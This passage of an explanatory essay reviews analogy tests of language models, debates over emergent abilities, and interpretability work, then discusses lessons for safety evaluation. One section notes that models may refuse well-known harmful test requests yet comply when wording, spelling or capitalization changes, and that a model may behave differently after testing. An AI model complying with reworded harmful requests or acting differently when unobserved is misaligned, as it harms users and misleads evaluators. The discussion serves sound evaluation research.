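Lewis and Mitchell ran their own comprehension checks, asking the models for the letter just after or just before a given letter in each altered alphabet. The models mostly passed. When the question involved letters that had moved, GPT-4 got every "after" question and 97 per cent of the "before" questions right. GPT-3.5 scored 95 and 75 per cent, and GPT-3 scored 82 per cent on the "after" questions, the only ones it took. But Lewis and Mitchell did not ask for the interval between two letters, which GPT-4 failed to name in Webb's test, so these results do not refute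 the counting explanation.

Turning *j r q a* into *j r q h* requires knowing which letter follows *a*, and GPT-4 could answer questions of that kind. If counting was the obstacle, it must have come earlier, when GPT-4 had to notice that *w* is the letter after *k*. Noticing how two letters are related is close to what an analogy test is supposed to measure, so it is harder to dismiss as a side skill.

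The study with children gives mixed evidence for the counting explanation. Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly which letter comes one or two places before or after a given letter. All the models did worse with two places than with one, as that explanation predicts. But Claude 3.5 answered these questions about equally well in all three alphabets, while its analogy score fell from 68 per cent in the Latin alphabet to 46 per cent with symbols. It seems to have had information about the order that it did not use in the analogies.

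Language models can have trouble producing the right letter even in the ordinary alphabet. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a Gemma model saw two worked examples and then had to replace the first of three letters with the one before it in the alphabet. It copied the last letter every time but got the new first letter right in only 23.6 per cent of cases. This fits Webb's view that a model can follow part of a pattern and fail on a detail, though copying a letter is weak evidence that the model understood the pattern.

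Lewis and Mitchell also reject the claim that these puzzles require counting. A solver does not need to know that *b* is the sixth letter, only what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet provided. Hofstadter and Mitchell had kept arithmetic out of letter-string puzzles because they wanted to study general ways of making analogies. The objection is good for steps of one but weaker for Hodel and West's steps of two, where a solver has to track distance somehow. The designers' intentions also don't show which skills a particular model needs to solve the puzzle.

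Besides counting, the code turns an unfamiliar string of letters into a familiar string of numbers, which is a form of re-representation. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) lists re-representation, retrieval and abstraction among the abilities that Lewis and Mitchell's results call into question. Webb and colleagues accept that people do not write code to count letters, but argue that people also solve hard problems by converting them into easier ones. GPT-4 came up with this conversion itself, so it deserves some credit. The experiment shows what GPT-4 can do with a tool, but it can't show that the tool supplied only counting.

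Counting does not explain all of the critics' results. Choosing between two stories involves no alphabet, so counting cannot explain GPT-4's preference for the first answer. It also does not obviously explain why moving the blank in a matrix hurt performance so much. The reply dealt only with letter strings, and Webb and colleagues wrote that models may still depend on approximate retrieval in other kinds of reasoning, such as logic.

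The finding that GPT-4 with code did "about as well as people" rests on only 120 problems. According to the 2024 preprint of the reply, the team used so few because they had to mark its long answers by hand. They reran any problem GPT-4 declined to answer until it gave an answer. The error counts in the preprint's supplement show that it got 40 of 60 problems right with steps of one and 30 of 60 with steps of two. A score of 30 out of 60 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 38 to 62 per cent, so finding no significant difference on a sample of this size does not show that GPT-4 and people are equally good.

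The comparison also depends on which people took the test. Webb's online volunteers averaged 51.5 per cent on problems with steps of two, significantly worse than volunteers given steps of one. Hodel and West's students did about as well on the same kind of problems with steps of two as on Webb's originals. The students saw an extra example that introduced the scrambled alphabet, while the only example Webb and colleagues gave their volunteers did not use it. Differences in motivation or practice may also have mattered. GPT-4 with code would probably have looked less human-like compared with the students.

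### Newer models on a public alphabet

In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi gave Webb's scrambled-alphabet problems to five newer models (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*). Each model attempted 600 problems with steps of one and 600 with steps of two. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.17 | 97.33 |
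| Kimi-K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 |

Four of the five scored above the 51.5 per cent that Webb's volunteers averaged with steps of two. Long and colleagues took that figure from the 2025 reply and did not test any people themselves. GPT-5.4's result still rules out the idea that language models in general cannot solve these puzzles, and its score barely fell when the steps became larger.

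However, Long and colleagues used a single fixed alphabet from Webb's benchmark, and both alphabets in his study had been public since 2024 at the latest. His team had also posted its problems and results online, so the newer models could have trained on this material. Memorized answers alone would not easily explain why GPT-5.4's accuracy with steps of one rose from 89 per cent at low reasoning effort to 99 per cent at high effort, but a test with a new alphabet would have been more convincing.

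Long and colleagues also do not state whether the models could run code, although code made most of the difference in Webb's study. GPT-5.4's result would show that a model can now handle the altered alphabet by itself if it worked without code, but would mainly extend Webb's finding about GPT-4 if it had code.

Reasoning before answering may now help models count much as code did for GPT-4. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six recent models counted letters with 80.3 per cent accuracy without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with high reasoning effort. Counting letters differs from measuring intervals in a scrambled alphabet, but the result makes difficulty with counting a less convincing explanation when a current model fails after reasoning at length.

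The weaker models in the November test failed in different ways. GLM-5.3 lost half its accuracy when the steps became larger, which could well be a counting problem. Qwen's overall score hardly changed, but with steps of two it solved only 3 per cent of the problems that required repairing one wrong letter in a sequence. In Webb's preprint, GPT-4 with code had failed all 20 of its repair problems, and 16 of those wrong answers followed a valid but less abstract rule. For instance, if *x y l g w* becomes *x y l k w*, a solver can either restore the alphabetical order or put *k* in fourth place. Long and colleagues accepted only the answer in the key, so some of Qwen's errors may also have followed a valid but less abstract rule.

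## What the tests can tell forecasters and safety evaluators about emergent abilities

Forecasters use the word "emergent" differently from Webb. By calling GPT-3's skill at analogies emergent, Webb and colleagues meant that it could solve the problems zero-shot although nobody had trained it to. Forecasters take their meaning from research on scaling, which studies how models change as developers make them larger and train them with more computing power. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

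The 2023 study supports only Webb's sense of "emergent". The versions of GPT-3 that his team tested were variants of one base model that differed in their later training, so their scores cannot show how the ability changes with model size. The study is evidence of what one model could do with new problems, but it doesn't show whether the ability appeared suddenly or could have been predicted.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

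Arithmetic is a standard example of a sudden jump. In figures collected in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right and one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, but one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. If a dangerous ability emerged this way, tests on smaller models would give little warning of it.

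In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come mostly from how researchers score answers. They start from the finding that a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls smoothly as the model grows. For a model with *N* parameters, they write the loss as (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance *p* of getting one token right is then e^(−loss), which also rises smoothly. But if a five-token answer counts only when every token is right, the chance of success is roughly *p*⁵. This treats the tokens as independent, which they admit is only an approximation. The table shows the effect for a five-digit answer with one token per digit.

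| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The share of fully correct answers rises sharply even though the number of wrong digits falls by only one at each step. Schaeffer and colleagues re-marked the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by counting the corrections each answer needed, and the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing ways of marking.

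The same effect could occur with Webb's letter-string puzzles, because an answer with four right letters and one wrong one scores zero. A later model could solve many more puzzles even if its accuracy on each letter improved only modestly. A forecaster would learn more from the probability each model assigns to the right letters than from the share of puzzles it solves.

Partial credit has problems too. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) similarly notes that on multiple-choice questions, a model can give more probability to the right option without getting better at telling it from the wrong ones.

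A model that improves smoothly can still become dangerous suddenly, because the harm often depends on completing a whole task. A program for breaking into a computer either works or doesn't, however smoothly the model improved at writing each line. Smooth progress gives a warning only if somebody is measuring it and knows roughly how good the model must be to complete the task. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, therefore goes too far in suggesting that the metric argument could "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed", meaning the fear of unpredictable new abilities.

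*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all, since researchers also find sharp changes with continuous measures and inside networks during training. The survey leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

Whether a network learns a task also depends partly on chance. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and others, who trained at least 200 small networks at each size, identical except for their random starting values. Near the size where an ability appeared, most networks either learned the task or failed, with few in between, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. Someone who trained only one network at each size could have seen a sudden jump even though the odds of success had changed gradually.

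Baherwani, Chen and colleagues found similar results in language models of 14 to 410 million parameters (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026). They compared ten training runs at each of five sizes on a task that required continuing a repeated sequence. All ten runs learned the task at the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. Within a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply, even though probability is a continuous measure. The models were small and the tasks simple, but the results suggest that one training run per size is a poor basis for a forecast.

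### The 2023 forecast about stories

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on the story analogies, so Webb and colleagues predicted in the 2023 paper that "further scaling" would likely make models more sensitive to causal relations.

The forecast was based on GPT-4's score, so that score cannot confirm it. Lewis and Mitchell's later tests do not show whether the forecast was right either, because GPT-4 was again the strongest model they used. GPT-4 also tends to choose the first answer, so a high score on these stories partly reflects something other than causal understanding.

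The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 also does not isolate the effect of scale, because the two models differed in more than size. A fair test would use newly written stories, present the answers in both orders, and compare models of different sizes trained in the same way. Neither study did this. The forecast is plausible, given how much models have improved since, but these results do not establish it.

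### From behaviour to mechanism

Webb has since turned to what happens inside the models. With Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, he studied Llama3-70B, a model whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. Each problem consisted of two complete examples of a pattern and a third to finish. In an ABA pattern, the first and third words match:

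*house tree house*, *lamp river lamp*, *spoon cloud* ...

In an ABA pattern the first and third words match, so the word that completes *spoon, cloud* is *spoon*. In an ABB pattern the second and third words match, so the answer would be *cloud*. The team picked the words at random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Llama3-70B got 95 per cent of the problems right. It was given two worked examples each time, so this was not a zero-shot test.

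Llama3-70B is a transformer, a network that passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Yang and colleagues found heads that perform three steps:

1. In early layers, some heads compare the words within each example and represent the last word by its role, A or B.
2. In middle layers, other heads use the roles in the two examples to predict the role of the missing word.
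3. In later layers, a further group finds the word that has this role in the unfinished example and retrieves it as the answer.

To check that the early heads carry roles and not just words, the team copied their activity from one prompt into another. Suppose a second prompt reads *tree house house*, *river lamp lamp*, *cloud spoon*. It follows ABB, so its answer is also *spoon*. The examples in both prompts end with the same words, *house* and *lamp*, but they have role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. When the team copied the relevant activity from the second prompt into the first, the model shifted towards *cloud*. That isn't the answer to either prompt, so the copied activity must have contained the role.

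The team subtracted the model's score for *spoon* from its score for *cloud* and measured each shift as the increase in that difference after the copying. When they switched off the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers did comparable damage only when almost every head was off.

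This is good evidence that the model does more than recall familiar words. However, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the task has only two patterns and is much simpler than a matrix problem. The heads' output also retained some information about the particular words, so the roles were not fully abstract. The copying tests used only problems that the model had solved, so they cannot explain its mistakes. Chua (2026), in *Rethinking AI Reasoning through the Lens of Human Cognition*, reported from a workshop that Webb's laboratory had since seen similar patterns in models that take both images and text.

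Li and Webb then investigated what makes a network develop such a mechanism. They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns made of arbitrary tokens. For their causal test, they averaged a network's internal activity at the third token over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB. They then ran the network on a new prompt, subtracting one average from its activity and adding the other, without changing the text. If the network represents the rule separately from the tokens, its answer should switch to the one the other rule would give. Li and Webb call the share of prompts where this happens the flip rate.

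| What they varied | Less diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: flip rate near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50: 0% | 500: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

The result for 200 examples is unsurprising, because those networks learned their training problems and failed on new ones. In a more informative experiment, Li and Webb gave some tokens a fixed role during training, so that each of these tokens appeared only as A or only as B. The networks scored near the maximum on ordinary test problems however many tokens had fixed roles, but the flip rate fell from 98 per cent when no tokens had fixed roles to near zero when all of them did. Networks trained with 100 tokens, all with fixed roles, could no longer solve the problems when the researchers reversed the roles. An altered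 test can therefore reveal that two networks with the same high score solve the problems in different ways.

A plain network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach top accuracy. Data diversity mattered more than network design. Some networks with few tokens began to pass the causal test only long after their accuracy had levelled off. This makes forecasting harder, because a model can change how it solves a problem while its score stays the same.

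The small networks reproduced only the first of the three steps found in Llama3-70B and applied the rule differently. How the plain network applies it is still unknown. In most of these experiments, the test flips a choice between only two rules, a very simple kind of symbol. Li and Webb do not know whether large models, with their mixed data and long training, develop the same way.

Some researchers want evidence of this kind before they call any ability emergent. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that an ability is emergent only if a simpler description of the network's internal workings predicts what the network does; a rise in scores is not enough. Berti and colleagues turn this into three questions: whether a compact mechanism tracks the ability, whether changing that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether the mechanism predicts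 the behaviour without the details of individual parameters. Yang and colleagues' results are good evidence for a yes to the first two, but the traces of particular words count against an unqualified yes to the third.

Webb's papers also emphasize different implications of such mechanisms for human thought. Yang and colleagues see some vindication of the old claim that reasoning needs some form of symbols, innate or learned. Griffiths and colleagues stress that if ordinary networks can do what people do, those human abilities are no longer good evidence that minds are built from symbols. The two views are compatible. Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbolic systems such as logic and grammar describe the problems a mind has to solve, while neural networks show how a brain might approximate the solutions. They add that these networks usually learn from data that symbolic systems produced,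 including human language.

### Two ways a safety test can mislead

Webb discusses safety only in passing in his work on analogy, and mostly other researchers have connected the two. Berti and colleagues, for instance, want to understand emergent abilities partly to predict harmful ones such as manipulation. But Webb's dispute with his critics centered on two sources of error that can also affect safety tests: contamination, which can make a model look more able than it is, and auxiliary task demands, which can make it look less able.

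Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a model depends on what the test is for. If evaluators want to know whether a model could help someone write malicious software, underestimating it is the greater danger, since the developer may release it with too few safeguards. Evaluators who test a model without tools might miss what it can do for a user who has them. GPT-4, to take a harmless example, did better on problems with scrambled alphabets when it could run code.

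Contamination is the greater danger when a test measures good behaviour. A model may refuse the harmful requests in a well-known test because it has learned those requests, but comply when they are worded differently. Griffiths and colleagues note that changes in capitalization, spelling or tone can lead models to respond unsafely to dangerous requests. Evaluators can check for this by changing how a request is written while keeping its meaning, as Webb's critics did when they tested analogy.

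ARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Its independent organizers keep some of the puzzles private to limit contamination. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* describes a private set of 100 tasks, on which the winning programs in early competitions scored at most about 35 per cent. People can also raise a score by building their own knowledge into the software around a model, so for ARC-AGI-3, a later version, the ARC Prize Foundation concentrates on systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test.

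That policy suits a test of general intelligence but not a test for dangerous abilities, because people who want to misuse a model can write detailed instructions for it and give it whatever tools help. Evaluators therefore also need to try to draw out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation. This matters even on simple puzzles. On scrambled alphabets with steps of one, GPT-5.4 scored ten percentage points higher when it reasoned for longer.

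ARC also shows how hard it is to infer a mechanism from a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that GPT-3 had scored 0 per cent and GPT-4o 5 per cent before OpenAI's o3 did far better. It attributed the change to program synthesis, in which o3 combined things it knew into a new procedure for each task. A post on Webb's Bluesky feed, apparently about this result, called that explanation "ridiculous" and said that a neural network had matched average human performance. The post is probably Webb's own because it has no repost label, though a few colleagues' posts on the feed also lack one. Neither argument relied on an inspection of o3's internal workings, the kind of evidence Webb's later research looks for.

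Another unlabelled post on the feed praised an analysis showing that the size of an ARC problem strongly affects whether a model can solve it, even when the problem is otherwise the same. If so, some ARC failures reflect trouble perceiving the grid rather than finding the rule. An evaluator could check this by giving a model the same puzzle at several sizes.

### When models outscore people

A human baseline becomes less useful once models pass it. GPT-5.4 already scores far above Webb's volunteers on scrambled alphabets, so comparing it with them can no longer distinguish it from a better model. The baseline also depends on which people are counted. On ARC-AGI-2, the average person scored about 60 per cent, but the ARC Prize Foundation gives the human score as 100 per cent because it credits people with any task that a small panel could solve. A model that scored 80 per cent would beat the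 average person but still fail problems that people can solve.

Evaluators can instead compare a model's scores on familiar and altered versions of a task. A drop from 99 to 70 per cent is informative even if people score 50 per cent on both. Testing people is still useful for checking that the change has not simply made the task harder. Griffiths and colleagues also recommend examining errors, reaction times, uncertainty and the explanations that people and models give, as well as accuracy. They want "species-fair" tests that put people and models on roughly equal terms.

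Open problems rule out recall of the answer more firmly than newly made puzzles do, since someone can always suspect that a close copy of a puzzle was online. In November 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that a mathematician had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. No training text could have contained the proof, because it did not yet exist.

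Such a proof still cannot replace a set of test problems. One success doesn't show how often the model would succeed, and if a mathematician guides the model, the result is partly that person's work. The model may also have adapted known methods, as mathematicians do, and a correct proof doesn't show how it found them. A computer can also check an answer in mathematics, but safety evaluators often have no equivalent, for example when they want to know whether a model that behaves well in a test will behave the same way afterwards.
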